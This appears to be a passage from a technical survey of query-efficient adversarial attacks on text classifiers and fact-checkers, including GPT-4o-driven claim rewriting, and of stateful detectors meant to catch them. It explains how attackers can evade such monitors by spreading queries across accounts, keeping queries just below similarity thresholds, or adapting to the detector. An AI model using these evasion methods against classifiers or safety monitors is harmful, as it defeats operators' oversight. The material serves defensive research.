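| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | PivotAttack | 44.1 | 6.4 | 16.1 | 1.0 |
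| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion, trained on the task | PivotAttack | 32.1 | 6.4 | 3.9 | 1.6 |

Training Qwen2.5 on the task made it harder to attack and more accurate on ordinary reviews. On Yelp, its accuracy rose from 89.0% to 98.3%, and the attack success rate fell by three quarters. Such training would probably give a business that uses a language model as a classifier a good deal of protection, at least against attacks that can change only a few words.

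The highest success rate in the *PivotAttack* tests, 93.5%, means little because it comes from untrained Qwen2.5 on a task with ten question topics, where the model was right only 23.7% of the time before the attack.

All of these models are old or small by the standards of late 2026. Guo and colleagues also leave unclear which version of GPT-4o they attacked, because the name they give is that of a small text-to-speech model. The results show that using a language model doesn't solve the problem by itself, but they are little evidence of how today's best models would do.

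### A dictionary prepared in advance

Enhos and colleagues search for useful substitutions once and then reuse them on many texts. They ran a modified version of TextFooler on IMDB reviews and recorded the substitutions that changed the verdict. Each substitution of w′ for w then received a score:

score = C + L + F − S ± ε

C is the fall in the model's confidence in the correct label. L is the importance of the substitution in a simpler model fitted to the classifier's outputs. F is the share of attempts in which the substitution changed the classifier's prediction, and S measures how much it changes the meaning. The last term, ε, rewards or penalises a substitution according to how well it does in later attacks.

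Positive and negative reviews have separate dictionaries because a substitution that works in one direction seldom works in reverse. For example, replacing "brilliant" with "brainy" can make a positive review look negative, but the reverse substitution doesn't reliably make a negative review look positive.

To attack a new review, the program first queries the victim to choose the right dictionary. It then applies the highest-scoring substitutions one after another until the verdict changes or it has tried 30. Finally, it restores each original word in turn to see whether its substitution was necessary.

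Enhos and colleagues compared this with eight other attacks on 1,000 IMDB reviews, using BERT as the target model. E2A, the closest competitor, also prepares in advance, by learning from other texts which words matter. Adv-OLM uses a language model to help rank words.

| Attack | Success (%) | Words changed (%) | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextBugger | 91.9 | 7.4 | 735 |
| BAE | 55.3 | 3.0 | 805 |
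| BERT-Attack | 99.6 | 4.2 | 787 |
| TextFooler | 99.0 | 14.1 | 107 |
| PWWS | 97.4 | 7.4 | 1,439 |
| Particle swarm | 100.0 | 8.1 | 104,624 |
| Adv-OLM | 94.2 | 3.7 | 2,584 |
| E2A | 99.4 | 4.1 | 39 |
| Dictionary from the victim | 98.5 | 5.4 | 29.1 |
| The same, after 2,000 earlier attacks | 99.7 | 5.4 | 27.5 |
| Dictionary from a similar model | 97.7 | 5.0 | 31.2 |
| The same, after 2,000 earlier attacks | 99.3 | 5.0 | 30.0 |

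An average of 27.5 queries is probably close to the minimum for this procedure. If the reviews had the usual 215 words, the attack changed 11 or 12 words in each. Applying these substitutions one at a time and then testing whether each is necessary would take about 24 queries.

The altered reviews mostly kept their sentiment. Five English teachers each labelled 100 of them and gave an average of 95.6 the original label. But they rated the similarity to the original at only 3.6 out of 5, and often called the texts "clunky" or "unnatural".

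### What the preparation costs

The averages in the table leave out the work of building the dictionary. Enhos and colleagues give several conflicting figures for it. In one passage, they describe 100 successful attacks on each of 100 reviews for each of 200 common words, or two million attacks. In another, they mention about 250,000 scored substitutions, which a single fast graphics processor can handle in under an hour.

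If the lower figure is right and each substitution took only one query, an attacker who built the dictionary by querying the victim would have to attack over 3,000 reviews before using fewer queries in total than TextFooler did in the same tests. The 2,000 earlier attacks saved even less relative to the queries they used. They took about 58,000 queries, at about 29 each, and reduced the average by 1.6.

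But the attacker can build the dictionary on a surrogate model, without querying the target. This reduces the success rate by less than one percentage point and adds about two queries per review. The surrogate can be a different kind of network from the target. A dictionary built on BERT succeeded against WordCNN 96.8% of the time, with an average of 35 queries.

A defender can also build a dictionary and reverse any substitution that appears in it. Enhos and colleagues found that this worked well when the dictionary came from the protected model. WordCNN's accuracy on ordinary reviews was 90.5% when they protected it with its own dictionary, but only 62.3% with BERT's. A defender therefore needs a dictionary for each model, although an attacker can get by with one from a different model.

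### TextFooler's surprisingly low count

Enhos and colleagues don't explain why TextFooler needed far fewer queries than in 2019, but two of their settings may have made the attack easier. They accepted synonyms with a similarity of 0.5, below the published 0.7, and they trained their BERT on only 1,000 reviews, while IMDB has 25,000 for training.

An easier victim and looser synonyms reduce only the queries that test candidates. Ranking the words of an average review still takes 215 queries, so a program that queries the victim once for every word could not attack reviews of normal length with a total of 107. Much shorter reviews are an unlikely explanation, because PWWS, which also tests every word, needed 1,439 queries in the same experiment. The program may have ranked only some of the words or counted its queries differently.

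Guo and colleagues measured an average of 733 queries for TextFooler on IMDB. The figure of 107 is therefore a poor guide to how many queries TextFooler needs, and it probably understates how many the dictionary saves.

### Single words that fool a classifier

Some words change the label a classifier gives to many texts. *Single Word Change is All You Need* (Xu, Alnegheimish et al., 2024) reports this in successful attacks on BERT. TextFooler changed only one word in 49% of its successful attacks on MR texts and 17% of those on AG News texts. The same words also kept recurring. Inserting "online", for instance, repeatedly made BERT classify business news as technology.

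They measured a word's flip capability, κ(w), as the share of correctly classified texts whose prediction changes when the word w replaces another word at some position. To calculate it exactly, they tried all 30,000 words in BERT's vocabulary at every position, which took 115 hours on a GPU for MR and 197 for AG News. On MR, 95% of the words could each change the prediction on at least 12.4% of the reviews, and the 0.1% with the highest flip capability, about 30 words, could do so on as many as 49.4%. These figures include replacements that turn the sentence into nonsense.

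MIT's *A new way to test how well AI systems classify text* (2025) describes this research for general readers and says that 0.1% of the words could account for almost half of all the changed verdicts. That is a different claim, and the paper's numbers contradict it. The average word could change the verdict on 16.2% of MR reviews. Even if each of the 30 most powerful words could change the verdict on every review, they would account for less than 1% of the successful combinations of word and review.

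SP-Attack, the attack based on this finding, takes the 50 most powerful words and tries them at different positions in a text. It succeeded against BERT on 93.5% of MR reviews and 82.7% of AG News items, compared with 72.4% and 65.2% for TextFooler. It also preserved meaning better. Human raters thought 93% of its MR reviews kept their original label, against 69% of TextFooler's.

SP-Attack takes at least 50 queries even on an easy text, because it tries combinations of word and position until it has found 50 that work or has tried them all, and then picks the best. A 20-word review has 1,000 such combinations. An attacker could use fewer queries by accepting the first success, but the text might read worse.

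Choosing the 50 words also requires the model's gradients. Xu and colleagues suggest that an insider could calculate the list and leak it. Retraining the classifier would then make the list less useful. Their own retraining method, which adds single-word changes to the training texts, reduced SP-Attack's success rate on AG News from 82.7% to 33.7%, but only to 61.8% on MR.

### Finished texts from another model

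An attacker can also run the whole search on a surrogate and send the victim only the finished text. In the 2019 TextFooler tests, such texts often failed to fool a second model. BERT misclassified only 10% to 12% of the IMDB reviews altered to fool the two older networks. It misclassifies about 8% of unaltered reviews, so the alterations may have had little effect.

Short adversarial texts transferred between models better than long ones. At either length, BERT was harder to fool than the older networks with texts made to fool other models.

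The dictionary attack shows how much a few queries to the victim can improve an attack. It also prepares on a surrogate, but it then uses 31 queries to test its substitutions on the victim, adding more substitutions until the classification changes. It succeeded 97.7% of the time on IMDB.

### Rewriting a claim in ten queries

A language model can propose a complete new wording for each query instead of changing one word. Bethany, Choo and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines*, used this to attack fact-checking systems, which search for evidence and then label a claim true or false. Their attack sees only the label and can make at most ten queries per claim. It works in four steps:

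1. GPT-4o rewrites the claim.
2. Two similarity measures and a second use of GPT-4o check that the meaning is the same, and a smaller model checks that the text reads well.
3. The fact-checking system labels the new version.
4. If a check fails or the label is still correct, another copy of GPT-4o reviews all the attempts so far and writes new instructions for the next one.

The successful versions were longer than the originals, harder to read, and full of words like "reportedly" and "potentially". This attack has the same goal as word substitution and the same limits on what the attacker can see, though it uses a different method.

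Bethany and colleagues tested 500 political claims. ClaimBuster is an older system that looks for matching words, while the other three use language models and web searches.

| System | Success with revised instructions (%) | Success with fixed instructions (%) | TextFooler through a surrogate (%) | Success after simplifying the text (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifact | 40.3 | 35.9 | 2.2 | 20.8 |
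| ICL | 30.4 | 20.1 | 3.1 | 10.6 |
| Perplexity | 20.0 | 14.6 | 1.2 | 10.4 |
| ClaimBuster | 97.0 | 95.0 | 23.9 | 58.3 |

Most of the success came from rewriting, and revising the instructions added 2 to 10 percentage points. The last column shows a defence in which another language model simplifies each claim before the system checks it.

The comparison with TextFooler is unfair. None of the four word- and character-level attacks tested exceeded 3.9% on the three modern systems, but they apparently had only ten queries to the surrogate as well. That is too few even to rank the words of a typical claim, and a real attacker could query their own surrogate without limit.

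Chance may also have helped the rewriting attack. Web searches and language models can give different results each time, so each of the ten attempts is another opportunity for a mistake that the rewriting didn't cause. Resubmitting each original claim ten times would measure this effect. The checks on meaning are another weak point, because Bethany and colleagues calibrated them with human raters but did not have people judge the successful rewrites.

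### Few queries against a similarity check

Using fewer queries helps an attacker most when a service limits query volume. If a service allowed each account 100 queries a day, TextFooler, at its 2019 averages, would need two days for an MR review and 12 days for an IMDB review. In one day, the dictionary attack could alter three IMDB reviews, and the rewriting attack could work on ten claims.

A similarity check is harder to avoid. The five-neighbour rule from the previous section can flag an attack at its sixth query. The comparison below shows how the rule would do against each attack if the operator lowers the required overlap for short texts.

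| Attack | Queries to the victim per text | Would the rule catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler on MR | 166 on average | yes, while it ranks the words |
| LBA on MR | up to 50 | yes, soon after the random start |
| PivotAttack on MR | up to 100 | perhaps not by word overlap |
| SP-Attack | usually 50 or more | yes |
| Dictionary attack on IMDB | 27 to 31 on average | yes, about halfway through the substitutions |
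| Agentic rewriting | up to 10 | often not |
| Finished text from a surrogate | 1 | no |

Each new query in the dictionary attack adds one substitution to the previous query. In a review of 215 distinct words, two versions can differ in 17 places and still have an overlap of 0.85, so the sixth query, with five substitutions, matches all five earlier ones. The attack would normally need another six or seven substitutions to succeed.

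For one-sentence reviews, the same threshold would miss much of a low-query attack, because two versions of a 20-word review that differ in two places fall below it. LBA's random start may change six words, and its later queries differ from one another only in those six places. Any two of them therefore share at least 14 words, an overlap of at least 0.54. A threshold of 0.50 would match them all, and it would wrongly flag two unrelated 20-word reviews only if they shared at least 14 words.

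PivotAttack is unusual because it hides many words at once. If it hid half of them at random, two of its queries would have only about a third of their remaining words in common. But it replaces each hidden word with a marker for an unknown word. Hardly any honest user would send that marker, so an operator could find these queries without comparing them to each other.

The rewriting attack is the first in the table that could regularly finish before being flagged. It achieves 60% to 75% of its successes within four queries, too early for a rule that needs five earlier queries. These successes make up 24% to 30% of the claims sent to Verifact. The attack's versions also share little wording, so to catch it the operator would have to compare meanings with a sentence encoder and act after only two or three matches.

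A finished text from a surrogate leaves nothing to compare. On long reviews, the attacker pays for this with a much lower success rate.

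## Ordinary traffic, many accounts and attackers who adapt

Looking for similar queries is useful only if honest users rarely send them. This is doubtful for text, because people and programs copy text all the time. Attackers can also split their queries across many accounts, or change them once they suspect that someone is comparing them.

### Harmless near-copies

A text classifier may receive nearly identical texts for many innocent reasons:

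- A shop fills in a template, so its messages differ only in a name and an order number.
- Someone corrects a typo in a forum post and submits it again, or softens a comment that the forum rejected.
- Hundreds of people repost the same petition or press release, and some add a few words of their own.
- A customer tests the classifier with sentences that differ by one word, for example to see whether it treats "he" and "she" alike.

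A developer who runs TextFooler against a rented classifier to find its weaknesses sends the same queries an attacker would, so the provider cannot tell from the queries alone which of them is honest.

Tests on images show how much false positive rates depend on the traffic. *Mind the Gap* gave harmless images to Blacklight, the detector based on shared hashes, and to its own detector, which analyses the changes between queries. The table gives the percentage of images each detector flagged.

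| Harmless images | Blacklight | *Mind the Gap* |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, unrelated small photographs | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| ImageNet, unrelated larger photographs | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| Street scenes filmed from a car | 2.17 | 0.00 |
| Infrared images taken from the air | 16.92 | 1.29 |
| Heads in successive film frames | 25.47 | 17.99 |

Blacklight flagged none of the small photographs but a quarter of the film frames. Similarly, an operator who sets a threshold using unrelated film reviews could unexpectedly flag a customer who sends templated text.

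### A million queries a day

Even a low false positive rate produces many false alarms when attacks are rare. In an invented example, a service receives a million harmless queries and five attacks a day, and its detector flags every attack query. The table shows what percentage of the flagged queries would come from attackers at three false positive rates.

| Queries per attack | Attack queries per day | False positive rate 0.1% | 1% | 3.5% |
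|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5,000 | 83 | 33 | 13 |
| 166 | 830 | 45 | 7.7 | 2.3 |
| 30 | 150 | 13 | 1.5 | 0.4 |

*A Simple Yet Efficient Method for Adversarial Word-Substitute Attack* (2022) assumes 1,000 queries per adversarial example and estimates that they would cost an attacker $0.50 to $1 on a cloud service. TextFooler averages 166 queries on a one-sentence review, and the dictionary attack averages about 30 on a long one. The lowest false positive rate is the target Chen and colleagues used to set their threshold, and the highest is the rate Sabolić and colleagues measured on real conversations.

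Attacks that use few queries are therefore harder to find, both because they give the detector less to compare and because any flags they cause are a smaller share of the total.

False alarms can make up a larger share of flagged accounts than of flagged queries. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the 1,000 false alarms could come from 1,000 different customers, and only five of the 1,005 flagged accounts would belong to attackers. The operator could wait until an account has five flags before acting. If a million queries a day came from 10,000 customers sending 100 each, and false alarms fell on them at random, a given customer would have about a one in 13 million chance of reaching five flags in a day.

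False alarms are concentrated in certain accounts. If there are 1,000 false alarms, a single shop that sends 1,000 templated messages could have caused all of them, and its account would then look like a persistent attacker's. The operator needs to know how many customers behave like this, which the overall false positive rate doesn't show. If there are only a few, a person can check them once and exempt them.

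Checking every flagged text is expensive. With a false positive rate of 3.5%, a detector that screens a million harmless texts a day would wrongly flag 35,000 of them. At one minute per text, checking these would take 73 people working eight hours each. Rusert suggests that a company might also spend money on replacing an unreliable detector.

A stricter threshold lowers the false positive rate but makes the detector miss more attacks. Mozes and colleagues measured this tradeoff for FGWS, the stateless detector that replaces rare words. At false positive rates of 1% and 5%, it flagged between 33.6% and 90.0% of the altered IMDB reviews and between 31.7% and 67.2% of the altered short reviews in SST-2, depending on the attack and the threshold.

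### The trade-off between detection and false alarms

Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, derive an upper limit on how many attack queries a stateful detector can flag at a given false positive rate. They start with a simple model in which each query is a list of d numbers and the detector rounds each number to the nearest whole number. The detector flags a query if its rounded list matches that of an earlier query.

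Each harmless query lies near its own point on a grid of whole numbers, and counts as a false positive if it rounds to a different point. The attacker takes a harmless query and adds random noise with standard deviation β to each number. Then

detection rate ≤ 1 − [2 − 2Φ(0.5/β)]^d × (1 − false positive rate)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The expression in square brackets is the probability that the noise moves a given number by more than half a unit, which is enough to change its rounded value if it started at a whole number.

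With a single number and β = 0.5, that probability is 32%, so at a false positive rate of 1% the detector can flag at most 69% of the attack queries. Raising the false positive rate to 10% increases this limit only to 71%, while doubling β and keeping the rate at 1% lowers it to 39%. In this example, the limit depends much more on how widely the attacker spreads the queries than on the false positive rate.

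The formula sets much too high a limit for the detector when d is large. It uses the probability that the noise changes all d rounded numbers, although changing one is enough to avoid a match. With ten numbers, β = 0.5 and a false positive rate of 1%, the formula gives a limit of 99.999%. Using the probability that at least one number changes lowers the limit to about 3%.

Hooda and colleagues also prove a more general result for detectors that use an encoder and a distance threshold. It assumes that the encoder never stretches a distance by more than a factor K_U or shrinks it below a factor K_L. The limit on the detection rate then rises with

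(K_U / K_L) × (M / β) × 1 / (1 − false positive rate)

where M is the average distance between two harmless queries. Detection is easier if harmless queries are far apart and attack queries are close together. However, the last factor is 1.001 at a false positive rate of 0.1% and 1.010 at 1%, so the formula barely distinguishes between two rates that would make a great difference to an operator.

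Using an average is another weakness. False alarms come from the harmless queries that are closest together, such as those from customers who send templates, and a few such customers have little effect on the average distance among a million texts.

Hooda and colleagues tested Blacklight and PIHA, another detector based on image hashes, on up to a million harmless images. Flagging more attack queries always meant flagging more harmless ones, and this trade-off got worse as the attack queries became more spread out.

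Spreading the queries out also gives the attacker a less accurate estimate of which changes would help. Text attacks have a similar problem. If two queries differ in one word, a change in the score must come from that word, but if they differ in six, the attacker can't tell which words affected it.

### One attack from many accounts

A detector that compares each customer's queries only with that customer's earlier ones is easy to avoid. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) calls such a detector "trivially broken" because extra accounts cost an attacker almost nothing. The rule with five neighbours can't flag an account until it has sent six queries. TextFooler could avoid it by spreading its 166 queries for a one-sentence review across 34 accounts, and a dictionary attack with 28 queries would need only six. With 50 neighbours,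 TextFooler would need four accounts.

A shared store solves this problem, but it is much larger, so accidental matches have to be much rarer. Suppose one match is enough to flag a query and the operator wants a false positive rate of 0.1%. Two unrelated texts may then match about once in 100,000 pairs if an account's own store holds 100 queries, but only once in a billion if a shared store holds a million. Requiring five matches raises the shared store's limit to about seven in ten million. This assumes that matches are independent, and matches between reposts or templates are not.

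Tests on text requests suggest that a shared store helps, though against a different kind of attack. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* studied attackers who divide a cyberattack into harmless-looking tasks and give them to AI agents under different accounts. With ten harmless conversations for every harmful one, the shared monitor caught 81% to 87% of the attacks and flagged 2.4% to 3.1% of the harmless conversations. A monitor that judged each conversation alone caught 75% and flagged 2.7%. With 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, the shared monitor caught 66% of the attacks and flagged 1.5% of the harmless conversations, while the other monitor caught 55% of the attacks.

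Six people then spent two months trying to get past the shared monitor, using 1,159 user IDs. The monitor also helped against ordinary jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model ignore its safety rules, because the testers reused variants of the same prompt under different IDs and the monitor could compare them. An attacker who runs TextFooler from many accounts reuses far more text, since nearly every word stays the same from one query to the next.

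### Real conversations and coordinated accounts

Some of the best evidence on ordinary traffic comes from research on model extraction, in which someone copies a model by training another model on its answers. In *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, Khilar (2026) tested whether an operator could recognise such a campaign from the queries alone. The ordinary queries came from WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations. Khilar treated each internet address as an account, added 50 accounts controlled by an attacker, designed the monitor using one set of weeks, and tested it on 17 later weeks.

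The monitor looks for a group of accounts whose queries are unusual in the same way. When the attacker's accounts sent questions from a ready-made mathematics dataset, the monitor caught the campaign in 86% to 100% of the later weeks, with false alarms in about 2% of weeks. Monitors that judged each account separately caught almost nothing in the earlier weeks. When half the attacker's queries were ordinary, the best version of the monitor still caught the campaign in 50% to 96% of weeks, depending on the test.

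These results depend on the attacker controlling a large share of the accounts. The 50 accounts made up 14% to 50% of each group that Khilar tested, but they would be 0.05% of a service with 100,000 accounts. When the attacker controlled 2.5% or less of the accounts, Khilar found no detector that caught the campaigns reliably without too many false alarms.

According to Khilar, a campaign stands out only if it is more distinctive than the most distinctive group of ordinary users that week. Hundreds of students can ask about the same problem before a homework deadline, and a company's scripts may submit similar prompts from several accounts. Harmless customers testing the model with a standard set of mathematics questions triggered the monitor in 79% to 80% of the earlier weeks, about as often as the attacker did.

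No improvement to the monitor can help it distinguish an attacker from a harmless group that behaves in exactly the same way. Let π be the probability that such a group appears in a given week, and α the highest acceptable probability of a false alarm. Khilar shows that no test can then detect the attack with a probability above α/π. If such a group appears in one week out of five and the operator accepts a false alarm in one week out of 100, no test can catch more than 5% of the attacks. The same reasoning applies to a developer who tests a classifier with TextFooler. The operator would need other information, such as the customer's identity or advance notice of the test.

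The 2.5% limit probably doesn't apply to word-substitution attacks. Someone copying a model asks many different questions, because a slightly changed question adds little to the new model's training. Khilar therefore has to look for a shared topic, which is a weak clue when there are many customers. TextFooler's queries have almost all their words in common, so a shared store can match six near-copies of a review however many other customers there are.

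However, near-copies were common among ordinary users, so one of Khilar's scores gives a group a lower rating if its queries are nearly identical. A monitor that relies on this score might overlook TextFooler, while a detector that relies on near-copies might flag harmless groups. The paper doesn't report how often a rule like Blacklight's would flag them.

An operator who sets a threshold from past traffic also has to make sure that this traffic was harmless. When an attack campaign had been growing slowly during the weeks Khilar used to set the threshold, the best detector's success fell from 98% to 32%.

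### Attackers who know about the detector

Feng and colleagues showed that the stateful detectors of their day were weak against adaptive attackers. They tested four, including Blacklight and the detector by Chen and colleagues. Three protected image classifiers and the fourth protected a malware classifier. The best adaptive attacks raised success rates on several datasets from almost 0% to almost 100%.

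These attacks exploit what a refusal or a closed account reveals about how the detector measures similarity.

A detector that resists earlier adaptive attacks may not be safe against the much stronger kind introduced by Feng and colleagues. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested both kinds on four image datasets in *Query Provenance Analysis*. The earlier attacks succeeded about 8% of the time against the detectors Blacklight and PIHA, while the newer kind succeeded 78% of the time against Blacklight and 88% against PIHA.

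Researchers responded with detectors that use more than the similarity of two queries. The table shows how often the stronger adaptive attacks succeeded against three of these detectors. All the results are for images.

| Source | What the detector examines | Success against it (%) | Success against older detectors in the same tests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Query Provenance Analysis* | chains of related queries | 4 on average | Blacklight 78, PIHA 88 |
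| *Mind the Gap* | changes between successive queries | 0–5 | 71–100 |
| *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* | similar queries and the course of the scores | 0 | Blacklight 0 on CIFAR-10, 35–55 on ImageNet |

The figures in the last row come from only two attacks and 20 images per dataset. In these tests, the same kind of attack failed completely against Blacklight on CIFAR-10, but it succeeded at least 81% of the time in tests by Li, Zhang and colleagues. The attacks in the last row may therefore have been weaker, and the 0% is less impressive than it looks.

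### Judging how the queries change

*Mind the Gap*, published in 2025, subtracts each query from the next to find what has changed. It then measures the angle between two successive changes. If x₁, x₂ and x₃ are three queries in a row, it calculates

cos θ = (x₂ − x₁) · (x₃ − x₂) / (|x₂ − x₁| |x₃ − x₂|)

An image attack often adds fresh random noise to the same picture for each query. For three successive queries x₁, x₂ and x₃, the noise in x₂ is added in the first change (x₂ − x₁) and subtracted in the second (x₃ − x₂), so the two changes point partly in opposite directions and the cosine between them is about −0.5. Harmless images give widely scattered values. The detector collects the last 256 values in a histogram, which a small neural network classifies as attack or harmless traffic.

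TextFooler should leave the same trace. Suppose each text is represented as a list of word counts and no word occurs twice. The attack sends a version without word 1, then one without word 2, then one without word 3. From the first version to the second, word 1 returns and word 2 disappears. From the second to the third, word 2 returns and word 3 disappears. The two changes share only word 2, with opposite signs, and each has length √2, so the cosine between them is −1/2. It is also −1/2 when the attack tries three candidates in a row for the same position.

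Someone revising a draft usually changes different words each time, which gives a cosine of 0. Templates are a greater problem. If a shop sends the same message to Anna, Ben and Carla, "Ben" replaces "Anna" and then "Carla" replaces "Ben", so the cosine is again −1/2. The detector could not distinguish these messages from an attack that is testing synonyms, except perhaps by the absence of earlier queries that delete the words one by one.

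The detector would also be too slow for many text attacks. It needs 258 queries to fill its histogram, while TextFooler uses an average of 166 to attack a one-sentence review. A version for text would have to detect attacks from far fewer values.

Unrelated queries can also hide the pattern. *Mind the Gap* found that detection stayed perfect until the attacker sent about 1.5 harmless images for every attack query, and then began to fall. Detection returned to over 99%, even with ten harmless images per attack query, when a quick similarity check first removed the unrelated images.

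### Tracing chains of related queries

Li, Zhang and colleagues link each new query to the earlier query it most resembles. An attack repeatedly tries many variants of an image and then moves on to an improved version, so its queries form large connected groups. The detector adds up the similarities along all the links in each group and flags groups with an unusually high total. A neural network then examines the shape of each flagged group to remove false alarms.

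An adaptive attacker can keep any two queries just different enough to avoid Blacklight's threshold, but the total still grows with every query. Across all tests with ordinary attacks, the detector flagged 96% of the attack queries and 0.04% of the harmless ones, while Blacklight flagged 71% and 0.77%.

TextFooler's queries would also form this kind of group. For a review of 20 different words, each version with one word deleted is most similar to the original. Each version with a candidate replacement for the most important word is most similar to the version with that word deleted, because the two differ only by the replacement. A batch of templated messages would also form a large group with a high total. The neural network might distinguish the two groups by shape, but its harmless training examples were randomly chosen images, so it would need to be retrained on text.

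The detector needed an average of 20 queries to detect an attack, while Blacklight needed five. The delay hardly matters for image attacks that use thousands of queries. After 20 queries, TextFooler would have just about finished ranking the words of a one-sentence review, but a dictionary attack would have nearly succeeded. The detector also ignores groups of 15 queries or fewer, so it could not flag the rewriting attack, which stops after ten.

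### Adding the course of the scores

Harmless images can be very similar without showing any trend in the victim's scores. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, published in June 2026, uses this to remove false alarms. It first collects at least 15 similar queries, using a looser threshold than Blacklight's. It then takes each query's score for the class predicted for the first query and tests statistically whether later scores depend on earlier ones. If they do, it flags the sequence.

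The detector flagged none of 600 harmless sequences, including 200 from fixed cameras and 200 made of noisy copies of one picture. Blacklight flagged 196 of the 200 camera sequences.

In the longer tests, which mixed attack queries with harmless ones, the detector's false positive rate averaged 6% over five attacks on ImageNet and was 9% for one of them. The paper gives two conflicting definitions of this rate. If it is the share of harmless queries that the detector flagged, a rate of 6% means that a million harmless queries would cause 60,000 false alarms. If it is the share of flagged queries that were harmless, six in every hundred alarms would be false.

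This method might suit text classifiers because the operator always has the scores, even if customers see only the label. It could also distinguish templated messages from attacks, since changing the name in a message should not push the score steadily in one direction. But the trend would not appear until TextFooler starts testing synonyms, which on a 20-word review happens at the 22nd query. In the invented example with "The dull plot wastes a fine cast", the negative score jumps between 0.44 and 0.95 while TextFooler deletes words, then falls from 0.84 to 0.41, with one small rise, while it tests synonyms.

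An honest user can produce the same trend. If a forum rejects an angry comment and the writer softens it over several drafts, the toxicity score falls with each one. The queries and scores may look just like those of someone trying to sneak an insult past the filter, and the operator would have to read the final version to tell the difference.

### Adaptive attacks on text

None of these three defences has results for text. In November 2026, Sabolić and colleagues reported that monitors grouping similar prompts stopped standard iterative attacks on chat models' safety classifiers, but not attacks adapted to the monitors.

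Word-substitution attacks may be harder to adapt than jailbreak prompts, because an altered review has to stay close to the original while a jailbreak prompt can take almost any form. The abstract on Stateful Query Analysis, the main detector built for word-substitution attacks, doesn't mention an adaptive attacker, so it doesn't show whether this is true.
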